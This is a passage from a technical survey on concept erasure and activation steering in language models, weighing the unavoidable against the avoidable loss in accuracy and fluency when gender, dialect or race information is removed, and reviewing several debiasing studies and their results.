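Saillenfest and Lemberger used a version of the sentiment task balanced for both dialect and sentiment. If all four combinations of dialect and sentiment are equally common, the base-rate gap is zero. FaRM and KRaM lowered accuracy from 75.8% to 73.9%, and LEOPARD with 15 dimensions lowered it to between 67.4% and 70.2%. These losses exceed the proven minimum, although some loss may still be unavoidable if sentiment is harder to detect in one dialect than in the other.

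On tweets, Simai and colleagues' method matched the supervised version of Obliviator on the mention task without using any task labels. On the sentiment task, at a parity gap of about 3 points, it kept about 69% accuracy, compared with 67% for Obliviator with sentiment labels and 60% without them.

### Why a probe at chance doesn't prove independence

A probe is one predictor of the attribute, and the best possible predictor does at least as well. Apart from sampling error, probe accuracy therefore sets a minimum on leakage, and the actual leakage may be higher.

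In one of Akbari and colleagues' tests, neural network probes scored at chance on vectors from a single large encoder, while a support vector machine, another kind of nonlinear classifier, scored about 80%. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks scored about as well as the support vector machine. The attribute had been in the original vectors, but in a form that was hard for the networks to learn.

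They therefore report the highest accuracy from ten probes of two kinds, and also check whether a flexible probe can memorise the gender of the people it trains on. By the end of erasure, even its training accuracy was close to chance, which is stronger evidence of erasure than failure on new data alone. Simai and colleagues tried three further kinds of probe on their own vectors. On the mention task, where chance is about 50%, a neural network scored 52.9% and a method that looks up the most similar tweets scored 57.3%.

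Comparing a probe's accuracy with the majority share can hide leakage, even if the probe is ideal. Suppose that 74 of the 537 men in the example have vectors that no woman has, and that the other 463 men have exactly the same distribution of vectors as the 463 women. Anyone who sees one of the 74 vectors knows that the person is a man. But the best probe can only guess for everyone else, so it classifies 74 + 463 = 537 of the 1,000 people correctly, and its accuracy of 53.7% is the same as that of calling everyone a man.

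Something similar may have happened with LEOPARD. With 50 dimensions, the gender probe scored 54.1%, 0.6 points above chance for that dataset. But the professions that a classifier predicted from the same vectors still differed between women and men by a total variation distance of 0.145, about half the original distance. On a sample with equal numbers of women and men, someone could guess gender correctly about 57% of the time from these predictions alone.

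The same check on Obliviator reveals leakage that its probes may have missed. Akbari and colleagues report that the average parity gap across the 28 professions on BERT was 0.0204 before erasure and 0.0147 after. Multiplying by 28 and halving gives total variation distances of 0.286 and 0.206. (The first figure agrees with Saillenfest and Lemberger's 0.285.) Now guess "man" for each profession that the classifier predicts more often for men, and "woman" for the rest. This is correct for at least

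0.463 + 0.537 · 0.206 = 57.4%

of people. If the parity figure describes the end of the erasure, where probes scored close to 53.7%, the probes missed at least part of what the predicted professions reveal. Complete erasure would have brought the parity gap to zero, apart from sampling error.

A statistical test can detect dependence without training a probe. Simai and colleagues computed the HSIC between the erased vectors and dialect on new tweets, then shuffled the dialect labels 500 times to see how large the HSIC would be by chance. They repeated this on 20 separate samples of each size. If the vectors were independent of dialect, the test would find dependence in about one sample in 20.

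| Sample size | Mention: samples showing dependence | Sentiment: samples showing dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tweets | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 tweets | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 tweets | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The vectors therefore depend on dialect, but only weakly. HSIC fell by a factor of at least 67 on both tasks, and the original BERT vectors failed the test in every sample at every size. With only 1,000 tweets, the test would have shown no evidence of leakage.

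Jourdan and colleagues split the vectors into 20 components and delete those that matter most for predicting gender. They argue that no model can then recover the deleted information, but the remaining components may also reveal gender. They acknowledge that some components contain information about both gender and occupation.

### Does the loss come from the model or from the world?

Akbari and colleagues report that profession accuracy fell only mildly when Obliviator, given profession labels, erased gender from DeepSeek vectors. It fell much more when they applied the same procedure to BERT. They conclude that the trade-off is "a diagnostic of the specific model's learned dependencies" and not necessarily evidence of a real link between gender and profession.

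The biographies and their base-rate gap are the same for every model, so the gap alone can't explain why the losses differ across models. A steep trade-off curve on BERT is therefore poor evidence about how closely gender and profession are linked.

But the curve also depends on the method. On the same BERT vectors, two methods differed by 13 to 18 points in profession accuracy at similar leakage. The loss on DeepSeek also looks larger in Simai and colleagues' comparison, where Obliviator's accuracy was at most about 70%, nearly 15 points below that of the original vectors.

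Gender and profession are linked in these data, and a small loss does not show that the link is weak. The highest possible accuracy after complete erasure is between 86.5% and 91.7%. DeepSeek's accuracy was below that range before erasure, so the theorem allows a loss of zero. A model that predicted professions with 95% accuracy would have to lose at least 3.3 points. As models get better at predicting professions from biographies, the base-rate gap will therefore account for more of the loss.

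Erasure on DeepSeek also appears to have been incomplete. The average parity gap fell only from 0.0205 to 0.0120, which leaves a total variation distance of 0.168 between the professions predicted for women and for men. At that distance, the minimum error is between 0.5% and 5.7%, instead of the 8.3% to 13.5% for complete erasure. Some of the remaining accuracy may depend on the correlation that complete erasure would remove.

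The experiment with skewed tweets tests the claim more directly because it changes the data and keeps the model fixed. The loss rose from 0.9 to 14.6 points as dialect and sentiment became more strongly correlated. A better model or method can reduce the loss, but neither can bring the error after complete erasure below the minimum set by the base rates.

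## Which bounds apply to steering

Steering changes a model's internal vectors while it runs, usually to make its output safer or less stereotyped. The goal is a different output, so the vectors may still reveal the protected attribute. Whether the bounds on erasure apply depends on the edit. These are four common edits, with the loss that each makes unavoidable for a predictor trained on the edited vectors:

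| Edit | What the vectors still reveal about A | Unavoidable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Add one fixed vector to every input | As much as before | None |
| Project out the direction between the groups' averages | Whatever nonlinear predictors can find | ρ² / R² of the label's variance, for linear predictors |
| Move one group's average onto the other's | Whatever nonlinear predictors can find | ρ² of the label's variance, for linear predictors |
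| Match the groups' whole distributions | Nothing | All the minimums for complete erasure |

As before, the label is a linear function of the vector, ρ is the correlation between the label and the attribute, and R² is the share of the attribute's variance that a linear prediction from the vector explains.

The demographic-parity bound applies to outputs, so it can cover any of these edits. For example, if a steered model's hiring decisions satisfy parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates, regardless of how the edit changed the vectors.

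Projecting out a direction is linear erasure. Steering usually leaves the later layers fixed, so the loss can exceed the figure in the table, as it did for some projections that Holstege and colleagues tested.

### Adding the same vector to every input

Let Z = X + v, where v is the same for every text. This edit removes no information about the attribute:

1. Subtracting v from Z gives back X exactly.
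2. For any classifier f trained on X, the classifier g(z) = f(z − v) makes the same prediction for every text. It is therefore just as accurate, for gender and for profession.
3. The same argument works in reverse, so the best possible accuracy is the same for X and Z. The mutual information with gender is also unchanged: I(A; Z) = I(A; X).

A linear probe can still predict the attribute after this edit by changing only its constant term, so the edit doesn't even achieve linear guardedness. Someone who doesn't know v can recover the attribute by training a new probe on the steered vectors. The erasure bounds don't apply here because they assume that Z hides the attribute.

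The surgeon-and-nurse population shows the difference between vectors and outputs. As in the earlier two-dimensional example, the first coordinate is 1 for men and −1 for women, and the second is 1 for surgeons and −1 for nurses. A fixed classifier predicts "surgeon" when the second coordinate plus half the first is positive.

| Added vector | Women labelled surgeons | Men labelled surgeons | Mistakes, fixed classifier | Mistakes, retrained classifier |
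|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 30% | 100% | 150 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 100% | 100% | 500 | 0 |

In the last row the fixed classifier satisfies parity, so it must make at least 200 mistakes. It makes 500, and the other 300 are excess loss. Adding a vector only moves a linear classifier's cut-off, and here the only cut-offs that equalise the two groups give everybody the same label. A retrained classifier makes no mistakes, because the vectors still contain all their original information.

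### Matching averages and covariances

*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) explains why steering is sometimes preferable to erasure. A model whose vectors no longer distinguish toxic from harmless text might produce more toxic text. The paper therefore studies maps that change only one group's vectors, such as those of toxic text, to resemble the other group's.

Their *mean matching* adds the difference between the two groups' averages to every vector in the first group. They prove that this is the smallest edit, by average squared distance, among linear maps with a constant term that change only that group and make the averages equal. LEACE's oracle version moves both groups to the common average, so its result differs from mean matching's only by a fixed vector. By the argument above, a retrained classifier can therefore do equally well on either result, and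 linear predictors lose a share ρ² of the variance in both cases.

Mean matching can make the attribute easier to recover because it shifts the groups by different amounts. Suppose each vector is a single number. Half of the women have 0 and half have 1, while a quarter of the men have 0 and the rest have 1. With groups of equal size, the best guess at gender is right 62.5% of the time. Mean matching adds 0.25 to every woman's number, so women now have 0.25 or 1.25 and men still have 0 or 1. The averages are now equal, so a linear predictor trained on these numbers does no better than one that ignores them. But no number occurs in both groups, so each person's number reveals their gender. This can't happen if the steering method has to predict gender from the vector, because the steered vector is then computed from the original vector alone.

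Their other map, which they call MiMiC, also matches covariances, which describe how widely the vectors spread in each direction. For a single number, it is

z = μ₁ + (σ₁ / σ₀) · (x − μ₀)

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the average and standard deviation of the group that moves, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those of the target group. If women average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and men average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, a woman's 3 becomes 7, because both numbers are one standard deviation above average. For whole vectors, a matrix replaces the ratio:

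W = Σ₀^(−½) · (Σ₀^½ · Σ₁ · Σ₀^½)^½ · Σ₀^(−½)

where Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the two covariance matrices. When both groups follow normal distributions, this map makes the distributions identical, and the bounds for complete erasure apply. For other distributions, it still protects against more than linear predictors. The average of any quadratic function of the vector is now the same in both groups, so the argument behind LEACE also covers predictors that multiply pairs of coordinates.

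Singh and colleagues also prove that MiMiC removes *bias by neighbours*, the tendency Gonen and Goldberg found for words with the same gender bias to stay close together after debiasing. The average squared distance between two random members of a group is twice the group's total variance. For members of different groups, it is the sum of the two total variances plus the squared distance between the groups' averages. Once the groups' averages and covariances match, the average squared distance is the same within and between groups.

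However, groups with equal average distances can still be distinguishable. In the two-dimensional example, women and men already have the same covariance, so MiMiC has the same effect as mean matching. It moves female surgeons to (1, 1.8) and female nurses to (1, −0.2), while male surgeons stay at (1, 1) and male nurses at (1, −1). All four points remain distinct, so the vectors still determine gender and profession.

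Singh and colleagues tested both maps on Bias in Bios, moving men's vectors towards women's. They used a small neural network with 96.8% accuracy to predict which vectors to move, then trained a new profession classifier. The gap is again the difference in true positive rates, in percentage points.

| Method | BERT: gap | BERT: accuracy | GPT-2: gap | GPT-2: accuracy | Llama 2 7B: gap | Llama 2 7B: accuracy |
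|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 79.9% | 16.8 | 67.6% | 14.3 | 78.6% |
| LEACE | 13.7 | 79.7% | 9.3 | 67.0% | 13.3 | 79.5% |
| Mean matching | 14.1 | 79.7% | 9.4 | 67.0% | 13.9 | 79.7% |
| MiMiC | 9.3 | 78.5% | 7.0 | 66.0% | 8.5 | 78.3% |

LEACE and mean matching gave almost the same results. This fits the theory if the vectors predict gender well, because R² is then close to 1. Matching covariances narrowed the gap further, but accuracy was 1 to 1.4 points lower than with mean matching. After MiMiC, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender, as expected by chance.

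They also varied the link between dialect and sentiment in tweets, keeping each evenly split. Steering reduced sentiment accuracy from 75.9% to 75.1% when there was no link, and to 63.5% when 95% of the tweets in African American English were positive. In the second case the base-rate gap is 0.9, so parity would require an error of at least 45%. If the test tweets had the same skew, the measured error of 36.5% means the outputs still violated parity by at least 17 percentage points.

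### A separate theory of what steering costs

Base rates don't determine how much a model's general abilities suffer when steering makes it refuse harmful requests. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, derive bounds from the model's last layer instead. This layer gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score and converts the scores into probabilities. They make three assumptions about steering with strength s:

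- At small strengths, the final vector moves a distance of λ · s, where λ is a constant.
- For each unit of distance, the move raises the score of every desired answer by at least Δ more than that of any undesired answer.
- On unrelated questions, the move changes the scores of the likely answers at random.

The bound on behaviour follows from the first two assumptions. Raising one answer's score by some amount relative to another's multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e to the power of that amount. Steering therefore multiplies the odds of a desired answer by at least e^(Δλs). If B is the probability of a desired answer minus that of an undesired one, and B₀ is its value before steering, then

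B ≥ tanh(½ · Δλs + artanh(B₀))

The published theorem omits the ½, but the proof includes it. Suppose a model gives the desired answer 25% of the time and Δλ is 1. A strength of 2.5 multiplies the odds by about 12, which raises the probability to at least 80%. The bound rises roughly in proportion to strength at first and then levels off near 100%.

On unrelated questions, random changes partly cancel. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 80% and two wrong answers have 10% each. Steering raises the score of one wrong answer by c and lowers the other's by c. The probability of the right answer becomes

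0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1 · (e^c + e^(−c)))

It falls to 78.0% at c = 0.5, 72.2% at c = 1 and 51.5% at c = 2, so each doubling of strength makes the loss about four times as large. Wolf and colleagues' general bound has the same form:

P ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) · b · (1 + ½ · k²s²))

where P₀ is the original probability of the right answer, k measures the size of the random changes per unit of strength, and b is a constant of at most ½. It holds with probability 1 − 2/T, where T is the number of likely answers.

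The theorems alone don't establish Wolf and colleagues' conclusion that moderate steering is worthwhile because the benefit grows linearly and the harm quadratically. The second theorem gives only a minimum loss, so it can't guarantee that weak steering does little harm. It also doesn't prove that weak steering does any harm, because b makes the bound start above P₀. The bound falls below P₀ only once k · s exceeds √2. The researchers' fitted values for k range from 0.33 to 0.66, so the strength must exceed about 4.3 at the lowest k and 2.1 at the highest.

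Their measurements are better evidence that weak steering does little harm to performance. They steered Llama 2 13B away from harmful and racist answers, and its chat version towards them, using directions computed from 128 pairs of contrasting texts. A strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the typical behaviour in every case, while the probability of correct answers to multiple-choice questions fell only moderately. Both this probability and performance on coding problems were highest near zero strength and fell along roughly parabolic curves.

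The tests support the shapes of the curves more than the assumptions behind them. Fitting the behaviour curves gave a Δλ between 0.5 and 3, but measuring it from the model's answer scores gave only 0.1 to 0.4. For harmful instructions, the model always chose its most likely next token, so each response switched abruptly at some steering strength. The researchers acknowledge that the average curve was smooth because different instructions switched at different strengths.

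### Where the quadratic law ends

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive the quadratic loss without assuming random changes. They study a simplified model that has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. The steering vector is the average vector of texts with some concept, such as joy, minus that of texts without it. Adding s times this vector raises the score of each token by s · M, where M is large for tokens that are more common after texts with the concept. In a given context, the cross-entropy loss therefore rises by

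log E[e^(sM)] − s · E[M] ≈ ½ · s² · Var(M)

where the averages use the model's original probabilities. There is no linear term because training has already minimised the loss. The increase is never negative, so on average over the training data, steering can't improve this model's predictions, though it could still help on a particular task.

The quadratic approximation is accurate only when s is near zero. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, with M = 1 and M = −1. At s = 0.2, the exact increase is 0.0199, close to the estimate of 0.02. At s = 3, it is 2.31, about half the estimate of 4.5.

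Real language models also rescale their vectors to a standard size before computing the scores. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that when the added vector is very large, the output depends only on that vector and not on the prompt, so the loss levels off. Such an output satisfies demographic parity, but it is as useless as labelling everybody a surgeon.

This also limits Wolf and colleagues' guarantee that strong enough steering produces a desired answer to any prompt. Their proof requires the final vector to keep moving in proportion to steering strength, which the rescaling eventually prevents.

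In experiments on eleven language models, loss on a million tokens of web text rose and then levelled off, as predicted. The probability that the output expressed the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve. In some of the exceptions, the model produced mainly punctuation.

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar curves for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers compared the probabilities of two matched answers, one expressing a concept and the other its opposite. The logarithm of their ratio first rose in proportion to steering strength and then levelled off. The two answers' combined probability, a measure of whether the model still produces sensible text, was highest near zero strength. Fine-tuning methods that change the model's weights showed the same pattern when the change was made stronger. Xu and colleagues suggest that strong edits push vectors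 outside the region the model learned to handle, but they assume this rather than prove it.

Neither study gives the best possible trade-off for a given model. *CANS* (2026), which steers by rescaling neurons, proves one for small edits. Let g describe how much the desired behaviour improves per unit of change in each neuron, and let the matrix F describe how quickly quality falls. If the allowed loss in quality is ε, then

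improvement ≤ √(2ε · gᵀF⁻¹g)

and a change proportional to F⁻¹g reaches this maximum. To double the improvement, one must accept four times the loss. The proof assumes that the improvement is linear and the loss quadratic. Unlike a base-rate gap, g and F belong to a particular model, so another model may have a better trade-off.

### Toxicity against fluency

Simai and colleagues measured this trade-off on Qwen2.5-7B. Using the encoder and decoder from their erasure method, they decoded each vector once as toxic and once as non-toxic, then added the difference, multiplied by a strength β, to the original vector. The parity bound gives no minimum loss here because toxicity isn't a protected attribute and the test compares no demographic groups.

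The model generated a 20-token continuation for each of 1,000 prompts. A separate classifier scored toxicity. *Perplexity*, computed with the unsteered model, is higher when text is less predictable. Topicality is the similarity between a continuation and its prompt.

| Strength β | Toxicity | Perplexity | Topicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.163 | 3.44 | 0.387 |
| 1 | 0.074 | 3.81 | 0.352 |
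| 2 | 0.037 | 4.77 | 0.303 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 6.86 | 0.263 |

Each added unit of steering strength roughly halved toxicity, while perplexity rose by 0.37, then 0.96, then 2.09, so later units removed less toxicity and reduced fluency more. The logarithm of perplexity, which corresponds to cross-entropy, grew faster than linearly with strength but slower than quadratically. This fits a law that is quadratic only near zero, although the theorem applies to fixed text, not to text the steered model generates.

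MiMiC reached the same toxicity of 0.018 with a perplexity of 7.66 and almost the same topicality, so at least 0.8 of its perplexity was avoidable. In an earlier test on GPT-2 Large by Singh and colleagues, MiMiC reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 25% to 9% but raised perplexity from 24.7 to 30.7. DExperts reached 2% at a perplexity of 27.2, so much of that increase was avoidable too, though DExperts requires additional training.

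Simai and colleagues also tried replacing each vector with the decoder's non-toxic version instead of adding a difference. Perplexity rose to 2,807. Encoding and decoding the vectors without steering did similar damage, so poor reconstruction caused the increase, not the removal of toxicity.

A further test shows that steered vectors can reveal more about a prompt's toxicity than the originals. New probes scored 86.8% at recognising toxic prompts from the original vectors, 99.2% after mean matching and 100% after adding a vector. Adding the same vector to every input couldn't have raised the score, so the edit must have depended on whether the prompt was toxic. Probes scored only 71.3% after MiMiC, but its map is invertible, and applying the inverse to the steered vectors brought the score back up to 84.9%.

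### Changing the gender in a vector

For gender, Simai and colleagues edited the final vector that Llama 2 7B computed for each biography. They checked how often the model then preferred words of the target gender and trained new probes to recover the person's original gender and profession.

| Method | Prefers target gender | Original gender recovered | Profession recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.1% | 56.2% |
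| Mean matching | 81.4% | 93.8% | 56.2% |
| Adding a vector | 92.6% | 99.3% | 56.2% |
| MiMiC | 90.2% | 89.1% | 54.4% |
| Decoding with the other gender | 99.2% | 63.3% | 49.5% |

The two methods that only shift vectors changed the model's word choices without reducing profession accuracy, but they made the original gender easier to recover. Only decoding removed much of the gender information, and it lowered profession accuracy by 6.7 points. When the model generated 40 tokens with this edit at every step, perplexity rose from 2.28 to 8.97. Adding the decoded difference at a strength of 1 kept perplexity at 2.46 and profession accuracy at 56.1%. The model still preferred the target gender 89.5% of the time.

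MiMiC did much worse with a fixed profession classifier than in Singh and colleagues' tests, which retrained the classifier. The researchers changed women's vectors to male ones on three models. MiMiC's accuracy was 4 to 6 points lower than mean matching's, and its gap in true positive rates was larger on every model. On BERT, the gap was 15.4 points for MiMiC and 10.9 for mean matching. Singh and colleagues had found the opposite order.

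Simai and colleagues' method made a fixed gender classifier choose the target gender more than 99% of the time on all three models, but the vectors may still have revealed the original gender. After the researchers converted every BERT vector to the same gender, a new classifier predicted profession with 80% accuracy, almost as well as from the original vectors. When the same method erased gender almost completely, accuracy was only 72% to 74%. The converted vectors are computed from the encoder's output, so they can't contain more information about profession than that output does. The encoder used for steering must therefore have kept more information than the one used for near-complete erasure, and some of it may reveal gender.

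## General capability after debiasing a whole model

Erasing gender or race from a language model need not lower its score on most questions about chemistry, law and other general subjects. The melting point of iron is the same whether a text is about a woman or a man, so the base-rate gap is zero, and so is the minimum loss under demographic parity. With two exceptions, a drop on a test made up of such questions is therefore excess loss.

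Some answers depend on the attribute. For example, the patient's sex may rule out a diagnosis in a medical exam question. If one question in a hundred is like this, an eraser that leaves everything else intact lowers the score by at most one point. The other exception is joint entanglement, where erasure can force a loss across several tasks even if none of them has a base-rate gap, as in the example with two coin tosses. A language model uses the same vectors for a huge number of tasks. If another method erases the attribute just as completely from the same model but scores higher, the first method's extra loss was avoidable.

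Predicting the next word is a less neutral test, because that word may be "he" or "she". Suppose the preceding text always determines the next word, and half of all texts are about women and half about men. Suppose also that one word in fifty is "she" in texts about women and "he" in texts about men, and that the texts are otherwise alike. The two next-word distributions then differ by 0.02 in total variation distance, and completely erasing gender adds at least 0.02 bits of loss per word.

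### Erasing parts of speech at every layer

The most thorough test of erasure inside a running model concerns grammar, which isn't a protected attribute. *LEACE* describes an experiment on seven language models that removed linear information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer:

1. Fit an eraser to the vectors that enter the first layer, using about 4.2 million tokens with automatic part-of-speech tags.
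2. Apply it, and let the layer compute its output from the edited vectors.
3. Fit the next eraser to that output, and continue to the last layer.

Each edit changes the vectors in later layers, so erasers fitted on the unedited model could miss some of the information, although fitting them all that way would be simpler.

As a control, the researchers removed the same number of random directions at every layer. The table gives the loss on new text in bits per byte. SAL is the linear method without whitening, and the last column gives the loss from predicting each token from its overall frequency.

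| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Removing random directions had little effect, while removing part-of-speech information did a lot of damage. The researchers conclude that the models rely heavily on this information. This is plausible because a word's part of speech helps predict the next word, and the theory allows for a large unavoidable loss in such cases.

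Some of the loss is provably unnecessary, however. Guessing by frequency ignores the text, so it can't reveal any part of speech, yet its loss on the Pythia data is only 2.66 bits. LEACE raised the loss of Pythia 6.9B to 3.57 bits, at least 0.91 bits more than erasure requires. On the LLaMA models, LEACE's loss stayed below the frequency baseline, so this comparison doesn't show that any of it was unnecessary. But SAL's loss on LLaMA 7B was 1.51 bits higher than LEACE's, and both methods achieve linear guardedness, so at least that much of SAL's loss was avoidable.

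### Editing race and gender in hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real résumés and asked whether to interview each candidate. Paired versions of a résumé differed only in the name, which signalled race and gender. In simple tests, a warning against discrimination in the prompt prevented bias. When the researchers added details about a real company, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over White candidates and women over men.

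They then edited the vectors of several open models at every layer. Let u be a direction of length 1 that separates the two groups, and let b be the position halfway between the groups' averages along u. The edit is

z = x − (u · x − b) · u

so every vector ends up at the same position along u. The researchers found the directions with a separate set of short artificial scenarios, which makes the résumés a test of whether the edit generalises.

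The edit reduced the differences in interview rates to less than 1 percentage point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all. It also worked when the résumé had no name but mentioned an alumni network at Howard University, whose students are mostly Black, or Georgetown University, whose students are mostly White. Average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. Since the paired résumés describe equally qualified people, the model can reach equal rates in these decisions without making mistakes.

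The researchers measured general ability with MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Gemma-2 and Mistral 24B lost less than 0.5%, while the Gemma-3 models lost between 1% and 3.7%. Few exam answers depend on anyone's race or gender, so most of the Gemma-3 loss is probably beyond what erasing that information requires.

In a preliminary test, the researchers set the position along the direction to zero instead of b, and some models, including Gemma-3, could no longer give valid answers. At any one layer, the two edits differ only by the fixed vector b · u, so both leave the same information in place. Erasure therefore can't explain the extra damage from using zero. The later layers had learned to process vectors near the average, and zero was far from the average position along the direction.

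The edit doesn't guarantee even linear erasure. To reduce the loss on Gemma-3, the researchers divided each coordinate of the difference between the groups' averages by its standard deviation before computing u, so u may not point along that difference. Suppose the averages differ by (2, 1) and the standard deviations are 2 and 1. Then u points along (1, 1), and after the edit the averages still differ by (0.5, −0.5), which a linear probe could use to recover the attribute. The interview rates are good evidence of fairer decisions, but they don't measure how much capability the model would lose if race or gender were erased from it.

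### Steering and removing attention heads

In *BiasGym*, Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) tried to stop five models from repeating stereotypes about nationalities, such as the claim that people from a certain country are always late. They added a new token to the vocabulary and trained only its vectors on 500 short paragraphs, so that it stood for an invented country associated with the stereotype. The token helped them find the attention heads (components that move information between words) that contribute most to stereotyped answers.

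They then tried two remedies, setting the output of these heads to zero and adding a steering vector at a single layer. Another language model rated the stereotypes in the answers from 0 to 3.

| Model | Stereotypes: original | Steering | Heads removed | MMLU: original | Steering | Heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.49 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 68% | 68% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.34 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 61% | 61% | 56% |
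| Gemma 2 9B | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 72% | 72% | 70% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.15 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 75% | 75% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.12 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 54% | 54% | 54% |

Both remedies also used a prompt that warned against stereotypes. The prompt alone lowered the ratings to between 0.62 and 0.87, so it accounts for part of the improvement.

Steering didn't change the MMLU scores at this precision. But it adds the same vector to every input, which erases nothing, so the result doesn't show how erasing nationality would affect general capability.

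Removing 30 heads lowered MMLU scores by up to 5 points. Islam and colleagues tested whether the choice of heads mattered by comparing the removal of 12 heads they had identified with the removal of 12 random ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, removing the random heads lowered the stereotype rating from 1.49 to 1.22, about three quarters of the reduction from removing the chosen heads, which lowered it to 1.14. On the other models, removing random heads produced between 30% and 44% of the reduction. They report this control only for stereotypes, so removing any 30 heads could cause the same MMLU losses.

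### Editing weights with and without a retention term

Other methods change the model's weights. Many of them use StereoSet, a dataset of sentences with a blank, such as "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys." Each sentence comes with a stereotyped word ("soft"), an anti-stereotyped one ("determined") and a meaningless one ("fish"). The *stereotype score* is how often the model gives the stereotyped word a higher probability than the anti-stereotyped one, and 50% is ideal. The *language modelling score* is how often it gives a meaningful word a higher probability than the meaningless one.

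*BIASEDIT* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained small networks to compute changes to a few of a model's weights. The main training objective makes stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences equally likely. A second objective, the retention term, keeps the probabilities of meaningless sentences unchanged.

| Model and bias | Stereotype score: without retention | With retention | Language modelling: original | Without retention | With retention |
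|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, gender | 52.6% | 49.4% | 93.4% | 41.0% | 84.6% |
| GPT-2 Medium, religion | 45.7% | 53.6% | 90.5% | 28.9% | 88.5% |
| Gemma 2B, gender | 50.8% | 48.6% | 94.6% | 65.3% | 89.8% |
| Gemma 2B, religion | 41.2% | 47.4% | 93.4% | 31.1% | 88.0% |

Without the retention term, GPT-2 preferred the meaningless word more often than not, yet its stereotype scores were good. A model that chose words at random would score a perfect 50%, so the stereotype score can't distinguish a fair model from a broken one. Adding the retention term prevented most of the damage and kept the stereotype scores about as good or better, so most of the damage wasn't necessary to reach those scores.

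The remaining loss depends on the test. Debiasing lowered the language modelling score of Llama 3 8B by 10 to 13 points. On three general tests, its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 65.2% on BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), from 80.8% to 78.9% on OpenBookQA (science questions), and by only 0.1 points on COPA (questions about cause and effect). The other three models lost at most 1.4 points on any general test.

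Xu and colleagues also tested four older methods that Meade and colleagues had compared in 2022. Of these, INLP changed each score on Mistral 7B by about a point at most, and Self-Debias lowered the model's language modelling score by 29 to 39 points.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, retested BiasEdit and found a larger loss on one model. Their table shows the language modelling score falling by 13.6 points for Mistral 7B and 26.1 for Llama 3 8B. The figures appear to be swapped, because the table's combined scores match only if Mistral lost 26.1 points and Llama 13.6. If so, the loss on Llama is close to that in BiasEdit's original tests, but the loss on Mistral is about three times the largest that those tests found on that model for any type of bias.

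BiasUnlearn, the researchers' own method, trains the model to assign lower probability to stereotyped sentences, with three safeguards. A retention term trains the model on anti-stereotyped sentences, a second term keeps its predictions on unrelated text close to the original model's, and the set of sentences to forget includes some anti-stereotyped ones so that the bias doesn't reverse. The researchers removed each safeguard in turn on GPT-2 Large, which scored 92.5% on language modelling before debiasing.

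| Version | Stereotype score | Language modelling score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 53.7% | 93.0% |
| No retention term | 47.6% | 57.7% |
| No term for unrelated text | 43.1% | 88.2% |
| No anti-stereotyped sentences to forget | 44.7% | 86.8% |

The training and test sentences both come from StereoSet, so the language modelling score may overstate how well the model works elsewhere. Simply training on anti-stereotyped sentences raised that score by up to 4 points, which Liu and colleagues interpret as overfitting. On six other language tasks, BiasUnlearn changed the scores of two chat models by between −3 and +5 points. Ratings of their conversations fell slightly, from 6.60 to 6.49 and from 7.83 to 7.68.

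### Fine-tuning for fairer answers

Keeping general ability is easy for a method that barely changes the bias. Xu, He and colleagues (2025), in *BIASFREEBENCH*, compared four kinds of training:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on anti-stereotyped answers.
- DPO trains it to prefer anti-stereotyped answers to stereotyped ones.
- Safe RLHF rewards helpful answers and penalises harmful ones.
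- The task vector method trains a copy of the model to be biased, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original.

The bias test asks questions that the text doesn't answer, such as whether a jogger or a wheelchair user is more productive. An answer counts as free of bias if it goes against the stereotype or says that the text doesn't settle the question. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

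| Method | Answers free of bias | BoolQ | COPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 85.4% | 94% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 52.1% | 85.4% | 94% |
| DPO | 58.6% | 85.7% | 93% |
| Safe RLHF | 46.1% | 83.4% | 97% |
| Task vector | 82.8% | 62.8% | 60% |

Supervised fine-tuning reduced neither general ability nor bias. The task vector greatly reduced both. Its COPA score of 60% is not far above chance, since each question has two options. The same method lowered COPA scores by 13 to 34 points on three other models. Some of the measured drop in bias may come from the loss of ability, because a model that fails to pick the stereotyped answer only because it is damaged still scores as fair.

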